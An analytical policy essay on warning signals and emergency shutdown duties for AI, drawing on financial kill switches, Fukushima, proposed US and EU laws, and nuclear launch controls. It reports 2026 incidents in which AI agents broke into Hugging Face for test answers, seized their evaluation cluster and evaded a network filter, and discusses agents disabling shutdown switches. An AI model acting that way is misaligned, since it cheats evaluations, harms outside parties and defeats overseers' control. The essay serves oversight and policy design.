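Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, built an argument on this in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Yudkowsky thinks the students stayed put because they didn't want to look panicky, and when each glanced at the others, they were also trying to appear calm. In his view, a fire alarm solves this even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door. Everyone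 hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He predicts that there will be warning signs with AI but never a shared signal like an alarm, because people will always be able to argue about whether the signs are real.

Part of Yudkowsky's case is historical. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. If the people closest to an invention can't predict it, everyone else is even less likely to. Yudkowsky also describes a conference panel at which famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative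 answers.

Yudkowsky also cites a survey of 352 researchers. One group, asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, gave a date 121 years away for a 50 percent chance. Another group, asked the same about every task, gave 44 years. Yudkowsky concludes that they had no real estimate to report. A commenter on his essay suggests that the first group may have pushed the date back to stay consistent with the answers they had just given about particular occupations. If so, the respondents still hadn't thought very hard, but the gap reflects less badly on them.

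Later events have mostly supported Yudkowsky on this point. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, an explainer on the argument, lists tasks that people once expected to signal the approach of AGI, including chess, Go, making art and driving cars. AI systems have now done them all, but there is still no general agreement that AGI is near. The explainer also distinguishes a fire alarm from a warning shot, such as an AI that tries to break out of a laboratory. A warning shot shows that a system is dangerous, and it can move people to act even if they disagree about how near AGI is. Lieu and Moran's bill is an example of such action, since it came after OpenAI's models "went rogue".

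Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts and led the survey Yudkowsky cites, doubts that fire alarms work the way he thinks. Grace (2021) points to a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment that adds an alarm. The person alone jumps up to investigate, while the people sitting with actors stay in their seats. In another filmed test, people hear an alarm and wait to be told what to do. She also discusses a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store that killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where customers had been strangely unwilling to leave. She treats this case cautiously because the alarm may have come too late to help.

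If alarms so often fail to move people, they can't be creating the shared certainty that Yudkowsky describes. Grace suspects that they mainly wake people who are asleep or alert those in another part of the building. In schools and dormitories, people also leave because they will get in trouble if they don't. She thinks people usually respond to danger gradually. One person sniffs the air, another agrees that something smells odd, and a third goes to look. Scientists and governments responded to the ozone hole and the risks of genetic engineering in roughly this way, without any single moment that convinced everyone.

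Grace accepts that fear of embarrassment makes people slower to react than they should be, and she says this process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge" of AI. She and Yudkowsky agree that groups underreact, but they disagree about how to respond. He concludes that people should act now because no clear signal will ever come, while she advises them to keep reading the signals and correct for the bias.

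Grace's most useful observation for lawmakers is that "fire alarms are built". Somebody decided in advance how much smoke should set off the alarm and what everyone should do when they hear it. OSHA's evacuation exemption, for example, requires a written policy establishing what the alarm means before any fire starts. Grace notes that whoever writes such a policy is calm and far from the danger, so they can be cautious without embarrassment. A law could do the same for AI by specifying a test result or a type of incident and what a developer must do when it occurs, whether or not anyone there feels afraid.

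Rules like that need practice. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay says people respond to fire alarms partly because schools have drilled them since childhood, and suggests that training may matter more than a perfect signal. OSHA's yearly lessons are based on the same idea, as is Lieu's remark about not inventing procedure in an emergency. An AI company could run a drill by announcing without warning that an agent has escaped its controls, then timing how long staff take to find it, cut off its access and tell the authorities.

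Drills don't show when an alarm should go off. People soon take the battery out of a smoke detector that goes off every time someone makes toast, and one that goes off only once there are flames is useless. For AI, the choice depends on how much time there is between the sign and the harm, so another commenter proposed asking researchers both what would count as their fire alarm and how much warning it would give.

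## The off switch as a legal duty

Somebody has to be able to act on an alarm about an AI system, and many lawmakers take that to mean being able to shut the system down. The fire extinguisher is a misleading model for a shutdown because it puts out the fire and leaves the building in use. Someone who sprays a fire that would have gone out anyway wastes only foam. An emergency shutdown stops the system's useful work along with its dangerous behaviour. If a hospital uses an AI model to schedule operations, switching it off may harm patients even when the alarm was right, and the amount of harm depends on what the switch turns off.

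### What a switch could stop

The smallest target for an off switch is a single agent. Its operator ends the program and cancels the passwords and access keys it was using, because the agent may have started other programs that hold the same keys. Other agents keep running, and usually only one unfinished task is lost.

A developer can also withdraw a deployed model by refusing every request to it. This stops all the agents that reach the model through the developer's service, including the great majority that were doing nothing wrong. Anthropic's two most powerful models went offline this way in June 2026, after the Commerce Department's directive.

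Stopping a training run disrupts the public less than shutting down a released model, because a model in training has no customers yet. Developers save the half-trained model at intervals, so they lose only the work since the last save and can resume later. Most of the cost is idle equipment. If a run uses 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each (both figures are illustrative), leaving them idle costs $4.8 million a day, or about $67 million over two weeks, and less if the company finds other work for them. Training may need an emergency stop because a model can do damage before its release. Developers now train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks as an agent and the training process rewards success.

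Someone could also cut the power or the network connection of a data centre. This works even if the software ignores commands, but it also cuts off unrelated companies with computers in the same building. A model that runs in several data centres also keeps running in the others. Ben Bergen, a cognitive scientist at UC San Diego who studies deception in AI models, therefore argues in KPBS's *Newsom signed an executive order to look into possible AI regulations* (2026) that nobody yet knows what a kill switch for such a model would technically mean.

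His objection is weaker against withdrawing a deployed model, because the developer's software controls which requests reach the model in all those centres, and the developer can change that software from one place.

### Stopping machines, trades and reactors

Factories have the oldest and simplest version of the off switch. The European Union's Machinery Directive of 2006 requires most machines to have an emergency stop that workers can see and reach quickly. The stop must halt the dangerous process as fast as possible without creating new risks. Releasing the button must not restart the machine, only make a restart possible. Manufacturers can't use the button as a substitute for guards and other protection. The directive exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, for instance because it would not stop them any sooner than the ordinary control.

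Stopping a factory machine safely can require more than cutting its power. A heavy drum keeps spinning after its motor loses power, and a crane that lifts scrap with an electromagnet drops its load. Engineers therefore choose between cutting the power immediately and keeping it on until the machine has come to rest, depending on which is safer. Similarly, abruptly ending an AI agent's program while it is moving a hospital's records between databases could leave some records in neither one.

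Financial markets offer a closer precedent because their off switch stops software. Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality". A firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of the unexecuted orders it has sent to trading venues. It must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. Without this information, a firm might have to cancel every order to be sure of catching the faulty ones.

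The American broker Knight Capital ran into trouble in 2012 because it had no such procedure for one of its main systems. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, reconstructs the events. Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July a technician installed new code on only seven of the program's eight servers. The eighth server still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code used the same on-off setting that had once activated it. Power Peg had originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the customer's order, but Knight moved the counter in 2005 without testing whether the function still worked.

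When the market opened on August 1, the eighth server began sending orders and had no signal to stop. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of others short. It lost over $460 million on these positions.

Knight had several chances to notice the problem. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The main risk monitor relied on a person watching it and didn't display the limits the person was supposed to enforce. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to the flow of orders. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second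 on average, so an automatic stop at the limit could have acted almost at once.

Knight did not disconnect the router even after senior staff saw the positions growing. It had no procedure for halting SMARS, and its technicians tried to repair the system while it went on trading. In the process they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well. The SEC concluded that Knight had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. According to a footnote in the SEC's order, one of Knight's trading groups already had an automatic shutdown that stopped certain strategies when they passed set limits on profit and loss. Knight had not applied this safeguard to SMARS, although it knew how to build one.

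An SEC rule already required Knight, as a broker, to have controls against erroneous orders. Its compliance department had concluded that its controls satisfied the rule, and the chief executive had signed a certificate in March 2012. But the department had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without asking what would happen if SMARS itself failed. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case, the first under that rule.

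European-style kill functionality would have only partly helped Knight. It cancels pending orders, so Knight would still have owned the shares it had already bought, and the router would have kept sending new orders until someone disconnected it. AI agents pose the same problem. A company can cancel an agent's queued emails and pending payments, but it can't recall emails already sent, and completed payments may be hard to recover.

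Nuclear reactors show how much danger can remain after a stop that works perfectly. When the earthquake of March 11, 2011 hit the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, the three operating reactors shut down automatically, as their designers intended. Control rods moved into the cores and ended the chain reaction. But the fission that had already taken place had left behind radioactive material, which goes on giving off heat as it decays, and no switch can turn that off. A rough approximation, the Way–Wigner formula, gives the heat as a share of the reactor's earlier power:

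P/P₀ ≈ 0.0622 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

P₀ is the power before the shutdown, P is the heat output afterwards, t is the time since the shutdown and T is how long the reactor had been running, both in seconds. For a reactor that had run for a year, P is about 1 percent of P₀ after an hour and 0.44 percent after a day. The two larger reactors at Fukushima each produced about 2,380 megawatts of heat in normal operation, so a day after the shutdown each would still produce about 10.5 megawatts, enough to boil away roughly 17 tonnes of water an hour. Pumps have to keep replacing that water, and they need electricity. The earthquake had cut the plant off from the grid, less than an hour later a tsunami flooded most of the backup generators, and all three cores melted.

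Once nobody is running an AI model, its weights are only a file, so the remaining danger comes from what the system has already done elsewhere, such as stealing passwords or planting a program that runs later without the model. A good shutdown plan therefore has to include people who can search the affected computers and replace the stolen passwords, just as a reactor's has to include cooling because the fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown.

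### What AI laws have asked for

California came close to requiring an off switch in 2024. Its legislature passed SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill on the largest AI models, chiefly those that cost more than $100 million to train. According to the summary in LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*, a developer would have had to implement "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began training a model. A full shutdown meant ending the training and operation of the model and its modified versions, as far as the developer controlled them. The developer would also have had to describe in a written plan when it would carry one out, guidance that Knight's technicians lacked. It would have had to take into account the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Companies that rented out large amounts of compute would have had to be able to shut off the resources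 a customer was using to train or run models.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill because he worried that it would stifle innovation and that the smaller models it exempted might also be dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom creates panel on AI safety regulation, suggests possible ‘kill switch’* (2026). Neither concern was specifically about the switch, though the industry's criticism was more closely related to it. Companies including OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face attacked the bill, and Fiona Jackson's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (2025) reports complaints about "technically infeasible requirements". Jackson also notes that a later group of experts did not mention a kill switch in the report of recommendations they delivered to the state in June 2025.

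Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act provides for a stop button, though for a different purpose. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or help to run a power grid, must design them so that people can oversee them. Where appropriate, people must be able to interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The phrase "safe state" addresses the problem of the half-moved hospital records, and SB 1047 had nothing as explicit. But the button stops only one application. An employer could use it to stop a hiring program, and other companies would go on using the underlying model. The duty is not yet in force. An amending law postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as machinery, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital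 Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Montana considered the strictest rule for infrastructure and then dropped it. The rule was unexpected in a bill meant mainly to protect a "right to compute" against government restrictions. As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) would have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable that control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". A company carrying out a full shutdown would have had to consider the disruption it might cause. The company would also have had to test a plan for keeping the facility running without AI, and review that plan every year.

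None of this became law. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* confirms that an amendment removed the shutdown requirement. The enacted text, in Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires only a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised standard. The company writes this policy "after deploying the system", so the AI may be running the facility before any policy exists. A plan the company has prepared under federal requirements counts as compliance. One standard the law names, "ISO/IEC 4200", is apparently a slip for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI.

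The amendment also changed an example elsewhere in the law. Montana allows the government to restrict computing only for a "compelling" interest, and the original bill listed shutting down AI in critical infrastructure facilities as an example of one. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) instead lists making sure that such a facility develops a risk management policy. The list is not exhaustive, so a future shutdown rule could still survive a challenge in court, but its defenders could no longer cite shutdown as one of the statute's examples.

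In September 2026, Newsom returned to the idea of a kill switch, which he had earlier vetoed. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reports that his executive order gave officials and outside experts until November 16 to recommend changes to the law, but did not require companies to install anything. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) names the four experts.

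Their recommendations go further than SB 1047 did. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would have to develop "verified" protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state could use this power when a company refuses to contain a system itself, and that developers of large systems would have to demonstrate they can shut models down. They would also have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of the current 15 days.

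Knight's history supports the demand for a demonstration. Its reviewers had checked a list of controls, and its chief executive had signed a certificate. A more useful test would cut off a model while it was serving real requests, time how long the last agent took to stop, and then look for programs the agents had left running. Companies could do this on a model with few users, or in the middle of the night.

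UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu Agency report, describes a state order that would take effect immediately, though the developer could then ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger has passed. California's Office of Emergency Services would investigate every use of the power and update its guidance.

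None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from December 7, and Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January. A proposed ballot measure would create a state commission that could issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office's *All Initiatives*.

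Lieu and Moran's bill may have better prospects in the Congress elected in November 2026. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin sees signs of possible supermajorities for kill switches, though he finds this less clear than support for measures such as export controls. A supermajority matters because President Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

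### What developers have already stopped

The events of 2026 strongly suggest that developers can stop their own systems. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, to find answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had paused some of the reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and it did not start its largest planned run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks.

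OpenAI halted work more broadly in September, after an agent in a training run got around a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run, then paused other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of those models with tools.

So developers can halt training, even selectively, and restart it weeks later. This is good evidence about planned pauses but weaker evidence about emergencies, partly because the companies chose the scope and timing of the pauses. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to 13, but OpenAI did not work out until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report on the incident. Even a perfect off switch would not have helped during the attack, because OpenAI did not yet know it needed to use one.

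### Objections to the switch

People who accept that a switch is possible may still worry that someone will use it by mistake. The right amount of caution depends on the cost of stopping. Suppose that a shutdown costs C, that the disaster it might prevent would cost H, and that p is the probability that the disaster will happen without a shutdown. On average, stopping is worthwhile if

p × H > C, or p > C/H

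If taking a popular model offline for a day costs $100 million and the disaster would cost $10 billion, a shutdown is justified once the chance of disaster reaches 1 percent. About 99 in 100 shutdowns close to that threshold would turn out to have been unnecessary, although each was the right decision at the time. A law that penalised companies for every false alarm would therefore produce too few shutdowns.

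False alarms are a much greater problem for a switch that shuts down a whole model than for one that stops a single agent. If a monitoring program watched 5 million agent tasks a day and wrongly flagged one in 100,000, it would raise 50 false alarms a day. Stopping only the flagged agents would make customers restart 50 tasks, while taking the whole model offline each time would mean it was hardly ever available. It makes sense to let software stop single agents automatically, as a sprinkler opens, and to require more evidence before anyone withdraws a model from every customer.

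A related worry is that too much will come to depend on AI systems for anyone to turn them off. Montana's original bill sensibly addressed this by requiring a tested plan for running a facility without AI. Such a plan costs money every year, since staff have to keep up skills they seldom use, and a company under pressure to cut costs will be tempted to let it lapse. But the plan would recover part of its cost even if no government ever ordered a shutdown, because models also go offline through ordinary faults, and a power company has to be able to run its grid when they do. The bill was right to confine the duty to critical infrastructure, since it would be pointless for a small business that uses AI to write advertisements.

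Criminals could also take control of the switch and threaten to cut off every customer unless the developer paid them. A partial defence, already used in emergency stops on machines, is to make stopping easy and restarting hard. If the controls that shut a model down can't also restart it, change it or copy its weights, then someone who steals them can only cause an outage. Engineers also wire emergency stops so that a broken cable halts the machine. A data centre could similarly run a model only while it keeps receiving a permission signal, so an attacker who blocked the signal would stop the model. This design would cause more accidental outages.

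Bergen suggested to KPBS that an agent could also attack the switch, treating it as an obstacle to its task and disabling it first. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Paul Christiano (2026), who leads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but speaks only for himself, notes that the agents in the Hugging Face incident gained control of the computer cluster running their evaluation. A switch that sends its commands through a cluster would be useless once agents had taken that cluster over, so the incident is reason enough to keep stop controls off any computer the agents can reach, whether or not future systems tend to resist shutdown.

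The hardest problem may be that people with a working switch won't want to press it. The same arithmetic helps explain why. In the example above, society should accept a shutdown at a 1 percent chance of disaster. But suppose the developer bears the whole $100 million cost of the shutdown and, because its assets are limited, could lose at most $1 billion in the disaster. Its own threshold is then 10 percent. If the chance of disaster is between 1 and 10 percent, a developer that considers only its own finances will leave the model running when it ought to stop it. Staff have a similar but smaller incentive, since an employee who takes a popular model offline over a false alarm will have to explain the lost revenue.

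A written policy like those for fire alarms would help, because the employee on duty would only have to follow an instruction. California's experts propose giving the state the power to order a shutdown, which would cover cases in which the company refuses anyway. Christiano goes further and thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and risk management to slow down sharply later. The record so far gives his caution some support. OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary pauses mostly affected training and testing, where no customer loses a service, while Anthropic's most powerful released models went offline in June only after a government directive.

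## How nuclear launch codes and the two-person rule work

A law that requires an off switch also has to settle who may use it. People often turn to nuclear weapons for an answer and talk about "the nuclear codes", as if the president carried a password that launches missiles. The phrase runs together four different things:

- Sole authority is the president's power to order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's consent.
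- Authentication codes prove that an order is genuine. The president has one, and the crews who launch the weapons have others.
- A permissive action link is a coded lock, built into a weapon or attached to it, that keeps anyone from arming or launching it without the right code.
- The two-person rule requires at least two qualified people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. Launch crews follow a stricter version, in which two people must act together.

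These measures protect against different people, but none protects against the president. Sole authority keeps a general from starting a nuclear war, authentication keeps out an impostor, the lock hinders a thief, and the two-person rule restrains a single disloyal or confused officer.

### From the president to the missile

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) reconstructs the US nuclear launch process from official documents, earlier research and interviews with former officials. The United States designed this process mainly to respond to a surprise attack, and in that case it would go roughly as follows.

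1. Satellites detect the heat of an enemy missile launch almost immediately. Analysts at Strategic Command in Nebraska, which runs US nuclear operations, and at a joint US-Canadian warning centre in Colorado judge whether an attack is under way. If they think so, officials bring the president into an emergency conference with advisers, possibly within minutes.
2. The president considers the options. A military aide who is always nearby carries the "football", a 40-pound briefcase that holds secure communications equipment and a book of prepared strike plans. The president can choose a plan, ask for a new one or wait.
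3. The president proves his identity with a code on a plastic card known as the "biscuit". The card does nothing else. It can't unlock or launch a weapon.
4. The Pentagon's command centre turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters. The message gives the strike plan and the launch time, along with codes that show the order is genuine and codes that unlock the missiles and warheads. Sending it could take as little as a minute.
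5. Launch crews open locked safes, take out sealed cards and compare the codes on them with those in the message. If the codes match, the crews of land-based missiles select the targets and unlock the missiles.
6. At the set time, the two officers in each of these crews turn their keys together.

Land-based missiles can leave their silos two minutes after the crews receive the order, and submarines can launch theirs in about 15. Nobody can recall or disarm the missiles in flight. Speed matters because enemy missiles would take around 30 minutes to arrive from Russia and perhaps half that from a submarine near the coast. Some analysts estimate that detection and transmission would leave the president less than 10 minutes to decide, according to the Congressional Research Service.

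The crews check whether an order is genuine but have no way of checking whether it is wise. *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training* (2016), an account of work on the American land-based Minuteman missile, records an old maxim that if the cook brings a launch message with lunch and the codes match, the crew acts on it.

A Minuteman crew can't launch anything by itself. The National Park Service's *EWO Countdown* describes a former launch centre where the two key switches were 12 feet apart, so one officer couldn't turn both. Even when a crew turns its keys correctly, it casts only one vote. Five crews share a squadron of 50 missiles, and a launch takes votes from two crews, or from one crew and an aircraft.

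Knight-Boyle points out that six of the squadron's ten officers on duty could refuse the order and the missiles would still launch. This is true if the six make up three whole crews. But every crew needs both its officers to cast its vote, so four refusals in four different crews would leave the ground crews with only one of the two votes needed. An aircraft might then supply the other.

### Who can check the president

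The president can order a nuclear launch without anyone's agreement, but the officers who carry out the order all work under dual control. According to the Congressional Research Service, neither the military nor Congress can overrule the president. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the service thinks doubts about an order's legality are more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

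This arrangement is partly an accident of history. In July 1945 the Secretary of War and the Army's chief of staff approved the directive to drop atomic bombs on Japan, and the documents Knight-Boyle cites suggest that President Truman had little to do with issuing it. That August, Truman took control of any further use of the bombs. In 1948 the National Security Council adopted a policy that left the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president. President Kennedy remarked in 1962 that there was no logical reason for this, but that "history had given him this power."

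The president's sole authority to order a nuclear launch is one of the measures that keep rogue commanders from launching weapons on their own, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* Today's reformers worry more about the president ordering an unwise first strike.

Former officials find that worry exaggerated. General Robert Kehler, who once led Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that if a president unexpectedly ordered a strike, officers would ask why and call in advisers, since no incoming missile would force them to hurry. But this relies on people being willing to ask. In 1974 James Schlesinger, the Secretary of Defense, was so alarmed by President Nixon's behaviour that he told officers to check any nuclear order with him or with Henry Kissinger, the Secretary of State, though the law gave neither man a veto. In April 2026 a former CIA officer claimed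 that a general had blocked President Trump from using the codes. International Business Times UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?* (2026) reports that the White House denied the story, that nobody has corroborated it, and that no senior officer has a formal power to block the president in this way.

An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, *No single person should have the power to launch nuclear weapons* (2026), proposes that the president consult congressional leaders before using nuclear weapons first, with exceptions such as defeating an imminent nuclear attack. Limiting the rule to first use is sensible, because the best argument for letting one person decide is that there may be only ten minutes, and a president considering a first strike usually has longer. Several bills in Congress would restrict first use, and in some other nuclear-armed countries more than one person makes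 the decision, according to War on the Rocks.

### Always and never

People who work on American nuclear weapons talk about the "always/never rule". A weapon must always detonate on its target when the president orders it, and must never detonate otherwise. The official word for this is surety, which the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* defines as keeping weapons safe, secure and under positive control. Officers don't all use these terms the same way. A Minuteman instructor quoted in Wiese's *The myth of the big red button* uses "positive control" for the ability to launch on the president's order whatever goes wrong, and "surety" only for preventing every other launch.

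Either half of the rule would be easy to achieve alone, because a bomb with no locks would nearly always work and a bomb in pieces would never go off. But many measures that help with one half make the other harder. For example, a permissive action link stops a thief, but it also stops a loyal crew that hasn't received the code.

Engineers can sometimes avoid this trade-off. In a modern American warhead, a barrier shields the parts needed for a nuclear detonation from stray electricity. Two switches called stronglinks control whether current can pass through the barrier. Each turns on only for its own complicated pattern of electrical pulses, which lightning or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to imitate. A person has to enter the pattern for one of them, because the weapon does not store it. The other typically turns on when the weapon senses that it is on the expected flight path.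 The warhead also contains weaklinks, which are parts it needs to detonate and which fail early in a fire or a crash. A severe accident should therefore disable the weapon before the stronglinks fail.

The Department of Defense requires these designs to limit the chance of a nuclear detonation before a weapon receives the signals that enable and arm it. That chance must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in an accident. The United States has nearly 4,000 warheads, so if each just met the first limit, the chance that any would ever detonate in normal conditions would be about one in 250,000. These are design requirements that nobody could confirm by running a billion trials.

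Such limits are harder to set for people. Under the two-person rule, each person must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The military also screens everyone who works with the weapons, and a commander can suspend a crew member over bad debts, a death in the family or a prescription that causes drowsiness.

### The dispute over eight zeros

The code for unlocking Minuteman missiles may have been a much weaker safeguard than it looked. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974 (Jacobson, 2018, *Bruce Blair on a Nuclear Debate*) and later a researcher at Princeton, claimed that the code was 00000000 until 1977 and that every crew knew it. When the House Armed Services Committee asked about this, the military replied that no code of eight zeros had ever enabled a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code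 Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) responded by quoting the technical manuals. The version in force in 1973 says the dials on the unlocking panel would normally be set to 00000000. Its launch checklist tells a crew member to turn a switch beside the dials and includes no step for entering a code. The March 1978 version adds that step.

The dispute may partly be about wording. The 1973 manual also says that turning the switch made a "secure code" available to the panel that sends commands to the missiles. The zeros may therefore have been only a setting on the dials, with the real code stored in the equipment, in which case the Air Force's denial could be literally true. But the safeguard would have been just as weak, because crews had everything they needed to unlock the missiles until the code was removed from the launch centres. A declassified official history of 1977, which Blair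 also quotes, describes this change, which meant that crews would have to receive the code in the launch order.

The U.S. Air Force's *Fletcher Committee Report* (1961) recommended a device that would keep every Minuteman missile disabled until an enabling order arrived over the main alert system. By Blair's account, crews didn't need a code from outside until sixteen years later, and the Air Force made the change because it wanted to save money. Its plan to employ fewer crews and let one officer nap during a shift weakened the two-person rule, so it needed a technical lock to compensate. Blair adds that crews had been sleeping on duty all along.

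Even the relaxed rule proved hard to enforce. One officer may nap only while the launch centre's blast door is shut. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny* reports that the Air Force punished two crews in 2013 for breaking this rule. An intruder who got in would still have lacked the unlocking code, so the lock gave some protection even when crews broke the rule.

### What a second key changes

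Simple arithmetic shows how dual control affects both halves of the always/never rule. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two officers has a 0.001 probability of acting when there is no valid order and a 0.05 probability of failing to act when there is one, and that they make their mistakes independently.

If both officers must act, a wrongful launch requires two mistakes, so its probability is 0.001², or 0.000001. But an ordered launch now fails if either officer doesn't act. The chance that both do their job is 0.95², or 0.9025, so the chance of failure is 0.0975.

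If either officer can act alone, the probability of wrongful action rises to 1 − 0.999², or about 0.002. The probability that an order fails drops to 0.05², or 0.0025, because both officers would have to fail.

Minuteman voting improves on both arrangements. Treat each crew as two officers who must both act, so that a crew wrongly votes with probability 0.000001 and wrongly fails to vote with probability 0.0975. A launch needs two votes out of five. An ordered launch then fails only if four or five crews fail:

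0.0975⁵ + 5 × 0.9025 × 0.0975⁴ ≈ 0.0004

There are ten possible pairs of crews, so the chance of two wrongful votes is about 10 × 0.000001², or one in 100 billion.

| Rule | Wrongful action | Wrongful failure |
|---|---|---|
| One officer decides | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Both of two officers must act | 0.000001 | 0.0975 |
| Either of two officers may act | about 0.002 | 0.0025 |
| Two of five crews must vote | 0.00000000001 | about 0.0004 |

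The good results in the last row depend on mistakes being independent, which they aren't when the same false information reaches everyone. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that all the crews receive the same mistaken order with valid codes. Each officer obeys it with probability 0.95, as with any other order that passes the check. If two officers must both act, the probability of a wrongful launch is 0.0001 × 0.9025, or about 0.00009, which is roughly 90 times the figure for independent mistakes. With five crews, the probability is almost the full 0.0001, or ten million times the figure in the table. Extra crews don't help here, and better training makes the wrongful launch slightly more likely.

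If a false warning convinced the president to order a launch, his order would be genuine and every code would match. False warnings of nuclear attack occurred several times during the Cold War. In 2018 a state employee in Hawaii mistakenly sent residents an alert about an incoming missile, and the state took 38 minutes to send a correction to their phones. The military knew the alert was wrong because it had detected no missile.

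The remedy is a second source of information rather than a second person checking the first. American warning centres compare data from satellites, which detect the heat of a launch, with data from radars, which track the missile, because the same fault is unlikely to cause false readings in both. But the radars may not detect a missile until about 10 minutes after its launch, and a president in a hurry might decide before then.

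Officers can also influence each other. The 1961 committee recommended a simple barrier to keep the two officers from seeing each other during a launch. This would presumably make it harder for one to pressure the other. It might also help with the problem in the smoke-filled room, where people took their companions' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong.

Machines meant to back each other up can also fail together. At a base in Wyoming, one launch centre apparently began transmitting in the wrong time slot, which disrupted communication with 50 missiles for nearly 45 minutes, according to American Forces Press Service's *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say*.

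### Why an off switch needs the opposite rule

Launch codes and second keys make it hard to start something dangerous. This suits nuclear weapons because a wrongful launch could kill millions of people and nobody could undo it. A failure to launch a particular missile matters much less, because the United States would still have its submarines and the president could order a strike later.

An off switch is for stopping something dangerous, so the more serious mistake is usually failing to use it. Suppose a shutdown costs $100 million and a disaster costs $10 billion, as in the earlier example, and that one alarm in 100 is real. Two employees watch the system, with the same error rates as the officers. If both must agree to a shutdown, their mistakes cost an average of about $9.7 million per alarm, nearly all of it from disasters they should have prevented. If either can shut the system down,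 the average is about $450,000, including the extra false alarms. Copying the two-key rule from a missile silo would therefore make a company's off-switch errors more than 20 times as costly as letting either employee act alone.

Minuteman crews also have a stop command, called an inhibit, which is much safer to practise than a launch. *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training* explains that crews sent it to all their missiles every day, using the real code, to make sure it worked. They also tested the unlocking device daily, but with a test code that stopped just short of arming it.

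One Minuteman launch centre can try to block an authorised launch that others have voted for, but Wiese reports that several centres together can override that centre. The Air Force has a good reason for this, since otherwise one frightened or disloyal crew could stop a whole squadron from carrying out the president's order. In an AI company, the same design would let two employees who wanted to keep a model running overrule the one who had noticed the danger. An off switch should instead let one person stop the model and require several to agree before anyone restarts it.

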